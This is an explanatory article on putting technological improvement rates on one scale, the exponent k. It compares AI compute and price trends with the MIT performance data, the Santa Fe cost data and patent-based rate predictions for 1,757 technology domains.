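# How AI's rates of improvement rank against those of other technologies

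## Putting improvement rates on one scale

Technologies improve at very different speeds. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, put the gain in electric motors' power per kilogram at about 3% a year, while the optical fibre transmission capacity that a dollar buys nearly doubled every year between 1988 and 2002. Researchers have collected such records since 1936, when Theodore Wright published a study of the cost of building airplanes. They have collected more since 1965, when Gordon Moore, later head of the chip maker Intel, pointed out that the number of transistors on a chip was steadily doubling. The collections now include measured rates for dozens of technologies, from beer to computer memory, and rates predicted from patents for well over a thousand more.

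The records for artificial intelligence cover chip performance per dollar, the computation used to train a model, the price of a given level of ability, and the length of the tasks that models can complete. Most of them rise fast. To tell whether they rise faster than everything else on the lists, or only about as fast as the quickest technologies there, the rates must all be in the same unit.

Rates of improvement are currently reported on many scales. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, gives the growth of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the fall in the price of a fixed AI benchmark score as 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. People who study batteries and turbines mostly use percent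 a year, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### The improvement rate k

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, use a formula that most of this literature shares. If Q0 is a technology's performance at the start, its performance t years later is

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

where exp(kt) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power kt. The constant k is the improvement rate. Plot the natural logarithm of performance against the year and k is the slope of the line. The annual factor, the number by which performance multiplies in a year, is exp(k). The doubling time is 0.693/k years, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

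Every other way of quoting a rate converts to k in one step:

- An annual factor F gives k = ln(F). Training compute at 5× a year has k = 1.61.
- A doubling time of M months gives k = 8.32/M, so 5.2 months gives 1.60, the same figure within rounding.
- Orders of magnitude a year, multiplied by 2.303, give k. For 0.7 that is 1.61 again.
- Ordinary growth of g percent a year gives k = ln(1 + g/100).
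- A price fall of f percent gives k = −ln(1 − f/100). Roodman's 47% a quarter is 0.635 a quarter, or 2.54 a year, which is an annual factor of 12.7 and rounds to the published 13.

| k | Annual factor | Ordinary growth per year | Doubling time | Yearly fall in the price of fixed performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.03 | 3% | 23 years | 3% |
| 0.365 | 1.44 | 44% | 1.9 years | 31% |
| 0.65 | 1.92 | 92% | 12.8 months | 48% |
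| 1.10 | 3.00 | 200% | 7.6 months | 67% |
| 2.30 | 9.97 | 897% | 3.6 months | 90% |

Electric motors have a k near the value in the top row, while k is about 0.365 for computer chips and 0.65 for optical fibre. A k of 1.10 means tripling every year, and a k of 2.30 means improving nearly tenfold every year.

The last column shows why percentage price falls are a poor scale for fast technologies. A price can't fall by more than 100%, so large differences in improvement look small near that limit. A 90% fall multiplies what a dollar buys by 10 and a 95% fall multiplies it by 20, but the two falls are only five percentage points apart.

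How many times faster one technology improves than another depends on the unit used to measure the rates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, call AI's 13-fold annual price fall four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. They cannot have divided the annual factors, because 13/18 is less than one, which would mean batteries became more expensive every year. The claim makes sense if they divided the exponential rates, k. AI's k is about 2.56, and dividing it by 18 gives 0.14 for batteries, a price fall of about 13% a year. "18 times faster" therefore means that AI's price halves 18 times while the price of batteries halves once.

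### What "percent per year" means in the MIT papers

Much of the evidence on other technologies comes from a group around Christopher Magee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists estimated rates for 1,757 technologies as "percentage change per annum", but these percentages are easy to misread because they are values of k multiplied by 100. The fastest technology, network management for client-server applications, is listed at 228.8%. This means k = 2.288, a multiplication by about 9.9 each year, whereas ordinary annual growth of 228.8% would be a multiplication by about 3.3.

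The equations in these papers show that the published rates are exponents rather than ordinary yearly growth. Singh and colleagues define k as the constant in the exponent, as above, and calibrated their estimates on measured rates for thirty technologies. Triulzi and Magee published those thirty rates as decimals, each the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance over time. The rate is 0.651 for optical fibre and 0.363 for computer processors. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, also define the annual rate as the slope of ln Q against time, and they give the known range as 3 to 65% a year. The 65% is optical fibre's 0.651 written as a percentage, and it corresponds to ordinary growth of 92% a year.

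Moore's law also supports reading the rate for chips as a slope, though it would not be enough evidence on its own. A slope of 0.363 means that transistors per chip double every 1.9 years, close to the two years of Moore's law. Ordinary growth of 36.3% a year would double them every 2.2 years, which is also plausible.

The MIT notation correctly expresses improvement as a continuously compounded rate, as when a bank adds interest at every instant instead of once a year. For slow technologies, this rate is almost the same as the annual one. Candles, for example, improve by 2.8% a year on either measure. The difference is larger for the fastest-improving technologies, where AI has to be placed.

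A technology that gets five times better every year has k = 1.61, which the MIT papers would print as 161%. Sixteen of their 1,757 technologies would rank above it. Its ordinary growth rate is 400%, so comparing that figure directly with the MIT percentages would wrongly place it first, ahead of the technology at 228.8%. A technology that gets three times better every year, often described as 200% growth, has k = 1.10. It belongs beside mobility management in wireless networks, printed at 109.9%, rather than enterprise network security, which is printed at 202.5% and improves more than sevenfold a year.

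Other authors use percentages in the everyday sense. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes a doubling every two years as an annual rate of about 40%, which corresponds to k = 0.35. Epoch AI reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or k = 0.40. That is about a tenth faster than the k = 0.365 for integrated circuits, which Singh and colleagues quote as 36.5%. Comparing 49% with 36.5% directly would make AI chips seem to improve a third faster.

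### Why a single constant can describe decades

Quoting one k for a technology assumes that it improves by the same proportion every year, a strong assumption that holds up better than one might expect. Under what researchers call the generalized Moore's law, the performance of most technologies rises exponentially, or their cost falls exponentially, each at its own rate. In the data on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow the same kind of curve as computing, only more slowly. These data point against a remark by Bill Gates, quoted in the paper, that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has spoiled everyone. In the thirty series of Triulzi and Magee, a straight line on the logarithmic plot explains from 73% of the variation (superconductors) to 99% (camera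 sensors and fuel cells).

Individual products and components often follow S-curves, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau, but the technology as a whole keeps improving because new designs replace those that reach their limits. The usual objection is that technologies themselves follow S-curves. Singh and colleagues respond by citing Clayton Christensen, who found that the plateau for disk-drive components was specific to particular firms, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that a supposed limit in the optical machinery for printing chips did not last.

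Basnet and Magee propose a model to explain why technologies improve exponentially but at very different rates. In the model, inventors mostly combine existing ideas, and each new idea adds to the stock available for later combinations, so the stock grows exponentially. Rates differ for two reasons. Some technologies have parts that interfere with one another, so improving one part upsets the rest, and some gain more than others from a given change in a design variable such as size. The model accounts for the observed pattern but does not prove that these mechanisms cause it.

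Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over very long spans find growth faster than exponential, so a constant k may be a fair approximation only over fifty years or less. The choice of period also affects k in less dramatic cases, such as solar power. By their figures, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars), a fall by a factor of 2,330 over 57 years, or k = 0.136. Since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year, or k = 0.105.

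The solar calculation uses only the first and last points, a choice that Farmer and Lafond's model supports. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a constant amount plus a random shock that permanently shifts the level. The natural estimate of k is then the average yearly change, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel. The MIT group instead fits a line through all the points in a series of record-setting results, which treats each point's deviation from the line as temporary. The two methods agree on a long, smooth data series but can differ considerably on three or four noisy years, and several AI data series are about that length.

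### Wright's law and the growth of production

A rate per year treats time as the driver of improvement, although the passage of time alone does not improve a technology. Wright's law uses experience instead, measured by cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Each time cumulative production doubles, unit cost falls by a constant proportion. Cost is B·x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w measures how strongly cost responds. If each doubling cuts cost by a fifth, w is about 0.32. One common interpretation of the law is learning by doing.

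A cost record cannot distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law if cumulative production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as exp(gt), Wright's law makes cost fall as exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law with k = wg. For example, if cost falls by a fifth with each doubling of cumulative production, and each doubling takes two years, cost falls by 10.6% a year, or k = 0.11. Nagy and colleagues, who credit this point to Devendra Sahal, tested it on 62 technologies. They computed w for each technology from the rates of change of its cost and production, and found it nearly equal to the w fitted directly. In practice, production tends to grow exponentially. Of the six formulas they started from, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law only slightly behind.

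Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out that forecasts of cost based on production beat those based on time only if the growth of production fluctuates a lot, because only then can one see cost respond to it. In their data on 51 products, it mostly does not. They also left aside the possibility of reverse causation, in which a lower price can raise sales, and so production, without anyone having learned anything. Singh and colleagues mention a later study of military products in the Second World War, which attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time.

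Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, favor time over effort as the predictor of improvement, at least for comparisons across whole technologies. They measured effort by production, patents and revenue. The logarithm of performance fit well against the year for all 28 technologies, including those whose patents did not grow exponentially, but fewer than half fit well when patents replaced the year. They conclude that experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory, but that Moore's law better describes a long record spanning many designs.

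That is a good reason to rank by k, but k may also depend on how fast a technology's production is growing. If Wright's law is at least partly causal, two technologies with the same w will have very different values of k if production of one grows ten times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, so the speed of the build-out might explain part of any high improvement rate for AI hardware.

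### Performance per dollar and totals

Performance per dollar, per watt or per kilogram stays the same when someone buys a second unit, whereas a total grows whenever someone spends more. A city that buys twice as many buses, for example, can carry twice as many passengers even though the buses are no better. AI figures include both kinds of measure, and the computation in the largest training run is a total. Basnet and Magee call performance that does not depend on quantity "intensive." Benson and Magee build their metrics to reflect what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels.

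When factors multiply, their k values add, so a total rate is easy to split into its parts. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5× a year and training costs grow 3.5×, which correspond to k values of 1.61 and 1.25. The difference, 0.36, is an annual factor of about 1.4, which is roughly the growth in computation per dollar. Spending accounts for most of the 1.61, so using that figure to rank AI against other technologies would mostly measure growth in budgets.

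The older datasets don't consistently measure performance per unit of a resource. Many of the thirty metrics in Triulzi and Magee do. Genome sequencing is measured in base pairs per dollar, batteries in watt-hours per kilogram, and hard disks in megabits per cubic centimetre. Others describe a single artifact or system. Processors are measured in transistors per chip, aircraft in passengers times speed, power lines in watts times distance, and wireless communication in kilobits per second. Doubling the number of aircraft would leave the aircraft figure unchanged, but building a larger and more expensive aircraft would raise it. One could reasonably argue that the computation in a single training run is no worse a metric than passengers in a single aircraft, though the cost of a training run has grown so quickly that higher spending distorts the metric far more for AI.

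Inflation is a smaller complication. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for chips is in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, it is 45%, which lowers k from 0.40 to 0.37. Nagy and colleagues also adjust for inflation, which makes a large difference over several decades.

### Why the fits use record-setting points

In any year, the products on sale include old ones, cheap ones and ones made for unusual purposes, so a line fitted to all of them would partly track what people happen to buy. Triulzi and Magee therefore fit k only to record-breakers, the data points that beat all earlier ones across the whole technology, not just within one company or product line. Where they can, they also drop data from before 1976 in long series, to match the period their patent data covers.

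Epoch AI's chip figure instead averages over all the chips sold in a quarter, weighted by spending, so it changes when buyers switch to different chips. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At the end of 2025 the average was 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, while the best chip in the data, a Google design, offered 3.6 trillion. A trend line through the record-setting chips would differ from one through the averages, and could be steeper or flatter.

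Another drawback of selecting records is that a series of them can only go up, so it will never yield a negative k, however badly a technology does. Farmer and Lafond use costs from both good years and bad. The price of coal in their long comparison shows no trend over 150 years, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three.

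## The datasets of measured improvement rates

Nearly all the measured rates come from two families of data. One, from Magee's group at MIT, tracks performance, such as watts per kilogram. The other, built largely on a database at the Santa Fe Institute, tracks the cost per unit of a product. The median technology has a k of about 0.15 in the MIT data and about 0.07 in the largest published table of cost series.

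### Thirty domains measured by performance

The MIT data grew out of *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008), which measured how fast the storage, transport and transformation of energy had improved. Koh and Magee had already done the same for information. Each metric divides a technology's output by a limited resource. Energy storage, for example, is measured in watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. Where records allowed, the series go back more than a century. Information technology improved by 19 to 37% a year and energy technology by 3 to 13%. Koh and Magee attributed the difference to the greater modularity of information systems, whose parts interfere less with one another.

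A technology can improve faster than others and still perform far worse. Of the energy storage devices in the study, capacitors improved fastest, but they still held about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries.

"Storing energy" covers batteries, capacitors and flywheels, which work on different principles. The later MIT papers therefore use a narrower unit, the technology domain, which Basnet and Magee define as the artifacts that achieve one function using one body of knowledge. Magnetic disks and optical discs both store data but are separate domains.

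Benson and Magee searched scientific articles, magazines and industry reports for long, credible data series on as many technologies as they could find, which gave them 28 domains. They could include only technologies with available records, so the list is not a random sample. Basnet later added permanent magnets, and *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) added corn. The thirty series contain just under 400 data points, or about 13 each.

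The table shows the six slowest domains, the four around the median and the six fastest in Triulzi and Magee's data. The years cover the whole series, but the fits exclude points before 1976 where possible.

| Domain | Metric | k | Years | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 0.012 | 1996–2015 | 20 |
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 0.031 | 1881–1993 | 11 |
| Milling machines | horsepower relative to machining error | 0.034 | 1939–2012 | 6 |
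| Incandescent lighting | lumen-hours per dollar | 0.045 | 1883–1990 | 9 |
| Permanent magnets | energy per unit volume | 0.048 | 1917–2008 | 18 |
| Combustion engines | watts per kilogram | 0.057 | 1896–2002 | 24 |
| Fuel cells | kilowatts per dollar | 0.144 | 1970–1996 | 5 |
| Capacitors | watt-hours per kilogram | 0.146 | 1970–2005 | 9 |
| Power transmission | watts × kilometres | 0.149 | 1889–1983 | 10 |
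| Camera sensors | sensitivity | 0.156 | 1987–2008 | 11 |
| CT scanning | resolution ÷ scan time | 0.367 | 1971–2006 | 13 |
| 3D printing | speed × build volume ÷ (layer thickness × machine size × cost) | 0.376 | 1991–2006 | 5 |
| Memory chips | transistors per chip | 0.432 | 1959–2007 | 20 |
| MRI scanning | resolution ÷ (scan time × cost) | 0.475 | 1980–2006 | 6 |
| Wireless communication | kilobits per second | 0.504 | 1970–2009 | 15 |
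| Optical fibre | kilobits per second × kilometres per dollar | 0.651 | 1988–2002 | 13 |

The median k is 0.148, which means growth of 16% a year and a doubling every 4.7 years. The domains fall into two groups, with seventeen at a k of 0.156 or less, thirteen at 0.24 or more, and none in between. The faster group is mostly computing, data storage, communications and medical imaging, along with LEDs, genome sequencing and 3D printing, and it includes no energy technology.

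Most of these records are old. Eight of the thirty series end in 1996 or earlier, the aircraft series ends in 1975, and only the corn series runs past 2012. Optical fibre ranks first based on 13 data points from a 14-year period, and its rate may have been quite different since.

Part of the spread in k, from 0.03 to 0.65, reflects how many kinds of improvement the researchers chose to include in each metric. The k values of a metric's separate factors add up, and the fastest domains tend to have the most elaborate metrics. The 3D printing metric combines five quantities, and if each improved by only 7.5% a year, the total would reach the published 0.376. The electric motor metric combines only power and weight, and would probably show a higher k if it also included price, noise and lifespan. The number of factors doesn't explain the whole spread, because memory chips reach 0.432 on a simple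 count of transistors, and power transmission is only average even though its metric multiplies power by distance.

Which resource the metric divides by matters less. The MIT group collected 71 metrics for the 28 domains, and *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports similar rates whether the metric divides by dollars or by another constraint, such as volume. For combustion engines, power per kilogram has a k of 0.057, and power per dollar, from 1896 to 1971, has a k of 0.071. The second figure is a quarter higher, but either one places engines among the slowest domains.

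### How much judgment goes into one number

Barry and her co-authors got improvement rates for hybrid corn from 0.012 to 0.024, depending on the source, even though farmers have always cared about the same measure, bushels per acre. Their sources were university field trials in Illinois, Ohio and Kentucky, and yields they copied by hand from 70 seed company patents. The best yields in patents filed between 1985 and 2010 gave a rate of 0.015.

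Weather was the main difficulty, because a wet summer can hide the gains from years of breeding. To correct for it, Barry and colleagues searched the Illinois trials for varieties planted in the same region for several consecutive years. Changes in such a variety's yield are probably due mostly to weather, so they divided each year's best yield by the yield of one of these older varieties. The patent data were also limited, because most firms stopped reporting yields in bushels per acre and the sample contains only four patents from after 2010.

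The thirty-domain table uses 0.012, the bottom of the range, which means a doubling every 58 years, compared with every 29 years at 0.024. According to the same paper, average American corn yields more than quintupled between 1940 and 2015, which implies a k of at least 0.021. Corn is the slowest of the thirty domains on any of these figures, so the uncertainty doesn't change the ranking.

The rank of batteries depends on which estimate is used. Benson's 2014 thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, gives an improvement rate of about 3.4% a year for the energy that batteries store per unit of weight or volume. The later table gives 7.0% for energy per kilogram. At 3.4%, batteries would be level with milling machines, near the very bottom. A factor of two in the improvement rate, k, is therefore a realistic margin of error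 for some of these entries, even when the straight-line fit looks good, as it does for batteries, where the line explains 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95).

### The cost series

Nagy and colleagues collected data on 62 technologies to compare forecasting formulas, so each technology needed a unit that kept the same function throughout and at least ten years of unbroken cost and production figures. They included every technology that met these conditions, in four groups: chemicals, hardware, energy and other. The series are 10 to 39 years long. Because each has production data, the technologies can be ranked by how strongly cost responds to experience as well as by k. The MIT data mostly can't be used for the first of these rankings.

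Farmer and Lafond drew mainly on the same database, so agreement between the two cost studies is not independent confirmation. They dropped the production requirement and removed series that were too similar, which left 66. They then excluded 13 technologies whose costs did not show a statistically significant decline at the 10% level.

| Sector | Series | Kept | k of those kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
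| Chemicals | 43 | 39 | 0.01–0.12 | carbon disulfide, hydrofluoric acid, sodium hydrosulfite, one magnesium series |
| Energy | 10 | 4 | 0.04–0.10 | crude oil, gasoline, nuclear electricity, gas-turbine power, onshore gas pipelines, Brazilian ethanol |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 | 0.36–0.58 | none |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 | 0.02–0.08 | gas ranges |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 0.02–0.03 | cane sugar, US corn |
| Genomics | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | none |

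The filter removed most of the energy series, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. This is sensible for forecasting improving technologies, but it cuts off the bottom of the distribution needed for ranking. It makes almost no difference near the top, where a technology with a k of 0.20 improves faster than 48 of the remaining 53, or 61 of the original 66.

Five of the 53 technologies improved much faster than the rest: DNA sequencing (0.84), hard disks (0.58), transistors (0.50), memory chips (0.45) and laser diodes (0.36). Polyester fibre is sixth at 0.12, and the median is 0.07.

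The median is low in large part because chemicals make up almost three quarters of the set. The chemical series stop abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Comparing AI with the typical technology in this table therefore means comparing it largely with plastics, solvents and industrial metals of more than fifty years ago. Some products appear twice, although Farmer and Lafond tried to remove duplicates. Low-density polyethylene, for example, has one series with a k of 0.10 and another with a k of 0.08.

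The series vary in length more than those in the earlier set, from 8 years for sorbitol to 79 for milk, and many have only 15 or 20 points.

Cost per unit can also mislead because the unit may change. A kilowatt-hour was as useful in 1960 as in 2010, but televisions improved. Farmer and Lafond's series for black-and-white sets has a k of 0.07, which leaves out any gains in picture and reliability. Pollution controls and safety rules made coal and nuclear power cleaner or safer but also more expensive, and a cost series records only the expense. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that they would have had little data left if they had dropped every questionable case. The cost rates probably understate improvement, at least for consumer goods.

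### From solar prices to a fitted k

Solar panels are in both families, and the 1956 and 2013 prices already quoted let us follow a fit from start to finish. Farmer and Lafond give an average k of 0.10 for the 34 years of prices they analysed, which implies a third point of about $22 in 1980. All prices are in 2013 dollars.

| Year (t) | Price per watt | Watts per dollar (Q) | ln Q |
|---|---|---|---|
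| 1956 | $1,910 | 0.00052 | −7.55 |
| 1980 | about $22 | 0.045 | −3.10 |
| 2013 | $0.82 | 1.22 | 0.20 |

Inverting the price turns a falling cost into a rising performance, so that k comes out positive. Each point also beats the ones before it, so all three count as records under the MIT rule. The slope of the best-fitting line is

k = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where y is ln Q and the bars mark averages. The average year is 1983 and the average of ln Q is −3.49. The years therefore deviate from their average by −27, −3 and 30, and the logarithms deviate from theirs by −4.07, 0.38 and 3.68. Multiplying the pairs and adding them up gives 219.2. The squares of the year deviations add up to 1,638. The ratio is 0.134, so watts per dollar grew by about 14% a year.

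Three points are far too few for a serious estimate, but the arithmetic is the same with 35. The line explains 97% of the variation even though the rate fell by nearly half, from 0.186 in the years up to 1980 to 0.10 afterwards. When performance rises more than two thousandfold, almost any steadily climbing series will lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so a high R² can easily hide a slowdown of this size. Magee and colleagues screened their fits with confidence intervals as well as R², and they too warn that the exponential is only approximate even where R² is above 0.9.

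The starting date affects the rate more than the method does. The MIT group's 1976 cutoff, which has nothing to do with solar power, excludes the 1956 price and lowers solar power's k by about a quarter, from 0.134 to 0.10. Triulzi and Magee's figure is 0.095, from a series of 35 points between 1968 and 2009. Their *Technology performance time-series and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (2020) makes the full series public, including the points they left out, so anyone can refit the data with a different cutoff.

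### Where the two families disagree

Several other technologies appear on both sides. Comparing them gives some idea of how much a technology's rate depends on the dataset.

| Technology | k, MIT performance data | k, Farmer and Lafond's cost data |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0.095 (watts per dollar) | 0.10 |
| Memory chips | 0.432 (transistors per chip) | 0.45 |
| Processors and transistors | 0.363 (transistors per chip) | 0.50 |
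| Hard disks | 0.319 (megabits per cubic centimetre) | 0.58 |
| Wind turbines | 0.092 (watts per dollar) | 0.04 (Denmark) |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 (base pairs per dollar) | 0.84 |

The datasets give similar rates for solar power and for memory chips. Hard disks improved nearly twice as fast by cost as by density. Both rates can be correct, because a manufacturer can cut the price of a drive without packing more data into each cubic centimetre.

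One figure for genome sequencing is almost three times the other, very likely because they cover different periods. Both are rates per dollar, so the choice of metric can't explain the gap. The MIT series covers 1970 to 2004, and the cost series begins in 2001. In the later years the cost of sequencing fell by more than half annually, and a ranking made in 2004 would have missed most of that decline. Sequencing ranks eleventh of thirty in one table and first of 53 in the other. The higher figure is also uncertain, since the yearly changes behind it vary by about as much as the rate itself.

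The datasets differ much more in which improvement rates are normal than in which are exceptional, so the choice of dataset affects some newcomers' ranks more than others. A technology with a k of 0.20 would be close to ordinary among the 30 MIT domains, with 13 ahead of it, but in the top tenth of the 53 cost series, with only five ahead. With a k of 0.60, it would rank second in both datasets, behind optical fibre in one and DNA sequencing in the other.

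### Newer collections and the missing software

Since 2020, researchers have mostly studied a few technologies in more detail rather than covering more of them. The *Engineering System Evolution Database* (2020) has more than 100,000 data points, hundreds of times as many as the MIT series, but they cover only seven kinds of system: passenger aircraft, space launchers, cars, computers, refrigerators, lamps and direct-fire ground weapons. It is more useful for studying how one of these evolved than for ranking a new technology against many others. Other studies cover a single domain. In *Empirical estimation of metal powder bed fusion technological improvement rate*, Alves de Campos, Torres Ferreira and colleagues, including Magee, measured how fast one method of 3D printing in metal has improved.

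On the cost side, *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's chapter in a Santa Fe Institute volume, reviews a decade of work on models for such series and sets out a research agenda. The AI entries in its bibliography are a survey of AI researchers, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and two papers on language models as forecasters. None of these is the kind of performance record the chapter's models would need.

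Neither the thirty MIT domains nor Farmer and Lafond's 66 series include software. They cover processors, memory and electronic computation, which are good comparisons for AI chips, but they contain no measurements of how well a program does a task or how much computation it needs. Singh and colleagues say that researchers have rarely if ever measured software or clinical medicine over a long enough period to fit k. By their count, the domains with reliable measurements account for less than 15% of US patents, and they estimated rates for the rest from the patents themselves.

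## Rates predicted from patents for 1,757 technologies and for AI

Most technologies have no long record of performance, but nearly all have patents. Singh and colleagues used 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to mid-2015 to predict improvement rates for 1,757 technology domains. Their method relies on a pattern in the thirty measured domains, which tend to improve faster when their patents are more central in the network of patent citations.

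### Sorting patents into technologies

A technology domain combines a function with a body of knowledge, so finding its patents requires information about both. Until 2015, the US patent office classified patents under both the US Patent Classification and the International Patent Classification. The method uses the US classes to indicate function and the international classes to indicate knowledge. It treats the patents shared by a US class and an international class as a possible domain.

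Singh and colleagues checked all 283,824 pairs of classes. The US class for internal combustion engines has 62,113 patents, the international class for combustion engines has 35,318, and 20,575 patents are in both. If the two classes were unrelated, about 430 patents would be in both by chance, so this pair is a real domain. The US class for image projectors and the international class for electrical switchboards share only two patents, fewer than the nine or so that chance would produce. The researchers discarded such pairs as filing errors.

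Many patents fall into several overlaps, so Singh and colleagues assigned each one to the largest overlap it fell into. They then dropped every domain with fewer than 100 patents, which left 1,757 domains containing 97% of all the patents.

These choices barely affect the average predicted rate but can greatly change a single domain's. Assigning each patent to only one domain lowered the average by less than half a percentage point, but lowered one domain's rate by 76 points and raised another's by 62. The 100-patent minimum excluded more than 11,000 small overlaps, which the researchers concede may include important emerging technologies. The data also end two years before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was introduced.

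### Measuring how central a patent is

Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, and these citations form paths through the patent network. *Technological Improvement Rates and Evolution of Energy-Based Therapeutics*, which applies the same method to medical devices, describes the centrality of a patent B as the number of paths that run from some patent A through B to some patent C. This is the number of paths leading into B multiplied by the number leading out, so a patent with three paths in and four out has a centrality of 12.

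Singh and colleagues suggest two reasons why centrality might be associated with fast improvement. The first is that a technology that draws on many others benefits from their advances. The second is that other fields are more likely to adopt a technology that is improving fast. Centrality could be used to predict improvement under either explanation, even though it helps cause the improvement only under the first and results from it under the second.

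Raw scores aren't comparable, because older patents have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. The researchers therefore compared the real network with 1,000 randomized versions, made by swapping citations between patents. For example, if patent A cites B and patent C cites D, a swap makes A cite D and C cite B. A swap is allowed only if A and C date from the same year, B and D date from the same year as each other, and the balance of citations within and between classes stays the same. Every patent ends up with as many citations as before, of the same ages, but to and from different patents.

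A patent's score is the number of standard deviations by which its real centrality exceeds its average centrality in the randomized networks. The researchers then rank these scores among patents from the same year, which gives each patent a value between 0 and 1. A patent at 0.8 is more central than 80% of its contemporaries, after allowing for how much it cites and how often others cite it. The only input to the prediction is μ, the average of these values over all the patents in a domain.

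### From centrality to a rate

Earlier, Benson and Magee had predicted improvement rates by combining how often and how soon other patents cite a domain's patents. This combination had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured rates. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, tested centrality against several such predictors. They repeatedly fitted a line to 15 randomly chosen domains and used it to predict the rates of the other 15, with patent data up to successively later years. Centrality gave the most accurate and most stable predictions.

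Singh and colleagues fitted their own version of the line to all thirty domains:

k = exp(6.22μ − 4.97) × exp(σ²/2)

The line predicts the logarithm of k, so each increase of 0.1 in centrality (μ) raises k by 86%. The table omits the correction factor exp(σ²/2).

| Mean centrality μ | k before correction | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.033 | 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.156 | 1.17 |
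| 0.75 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 1.87 | 6.5 |
| 1.00 | 3.49 | 33 |

The correction is needed because the exponential of a quantity's average logarithm is lower than the quantity's average. It raises k by 21 to 25% in the predictions Triulzi and Magee published for the thirty domains.

Other papers often credit these coefficients to Triulzi and colleagues, but the inventors' patent application, *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* (2024), lists the coefficients from Triulzi and colleagues' paper as 6.16 and −5.02. Triulzi and colleagues used the centrality of the patents that a domain cites, which is available immediately, whereas Singh and colleagues used the centrality of the domain's own patents three years after they were granted. For the same μ, the two formulas differ by 5 to 12%, and the difference is largest where μ is highest.

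Since μ can't exceed 1, the formula can't give a k above about 3.5, or somewhat over 4 with the correction. In practice the limit is lower, because a domain could reach a μ of 1 only if all its patents were at the very top of their year. The fastest of the 1,757 domains has a μ of about 0.9. A domain's average patent would have to be more central than about 91% of patents from the same year to match the k of 2.54 that Roodman found for the falling price of a fixed AI benchmark score.

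The formula always gives a positive k, so it could not have predicted the rising cost of nuclear power.

### How the predicted rates are distributed

The average predicted rate is 19% a year (k = 0.19), but most domains are slower. More than 60% of domains have predicted rates below 12.5%, and 82.7% have rates below 25%. A small group of very fast domains raises the average.

The slowest domain, at 1.9%, is mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal. Handles, coat hangers and hammocks are not much faster. Singh and colleagues give a rate of 36.5% for integrated circuits, and 201 domains, or 11.4%, exceed it. Most of the 201 involve computing or telecommunications. Of the 174 domains in the broad category of computers and communications, 106, or 61%, are faster than integrated circuits, compared with about 6% of all other domains.

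All of the twenty fastest-improving domains involve software. Network management has a predicted rate of 228.8%, followed by systems for exchanging information across several channels, at 213.9%. The top twenty also includes software that measures and calculates engine settings, at 175.9%, while the design of the engines themselves is at 14.0%.

The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in predicted rates. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that research effort within a field matters less than what the field can borrow from other fields. They also argue that software improves quickly because programmers build it from modules that interfere little with one another, in line with Basnet and Magee's model.

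The researchers see further support in the shape of the distribution, which resembles the one Farmer and Lafond found in cost data. This support is weak because the formula takes the exponential of centrality, so even a symmetrical spread of centralities would produce many slow technologies and a long tail of fast ones.

The numbers above come from the 2020 preprint. Some figures changed in the journal version, *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021). According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the journal version gives rates from 2% to 216%, with information exchange across channels the highest, and puts integrated circuits at 42% rather than 36.5%. The dividing line in MIT News' chart is still at 36.5%.

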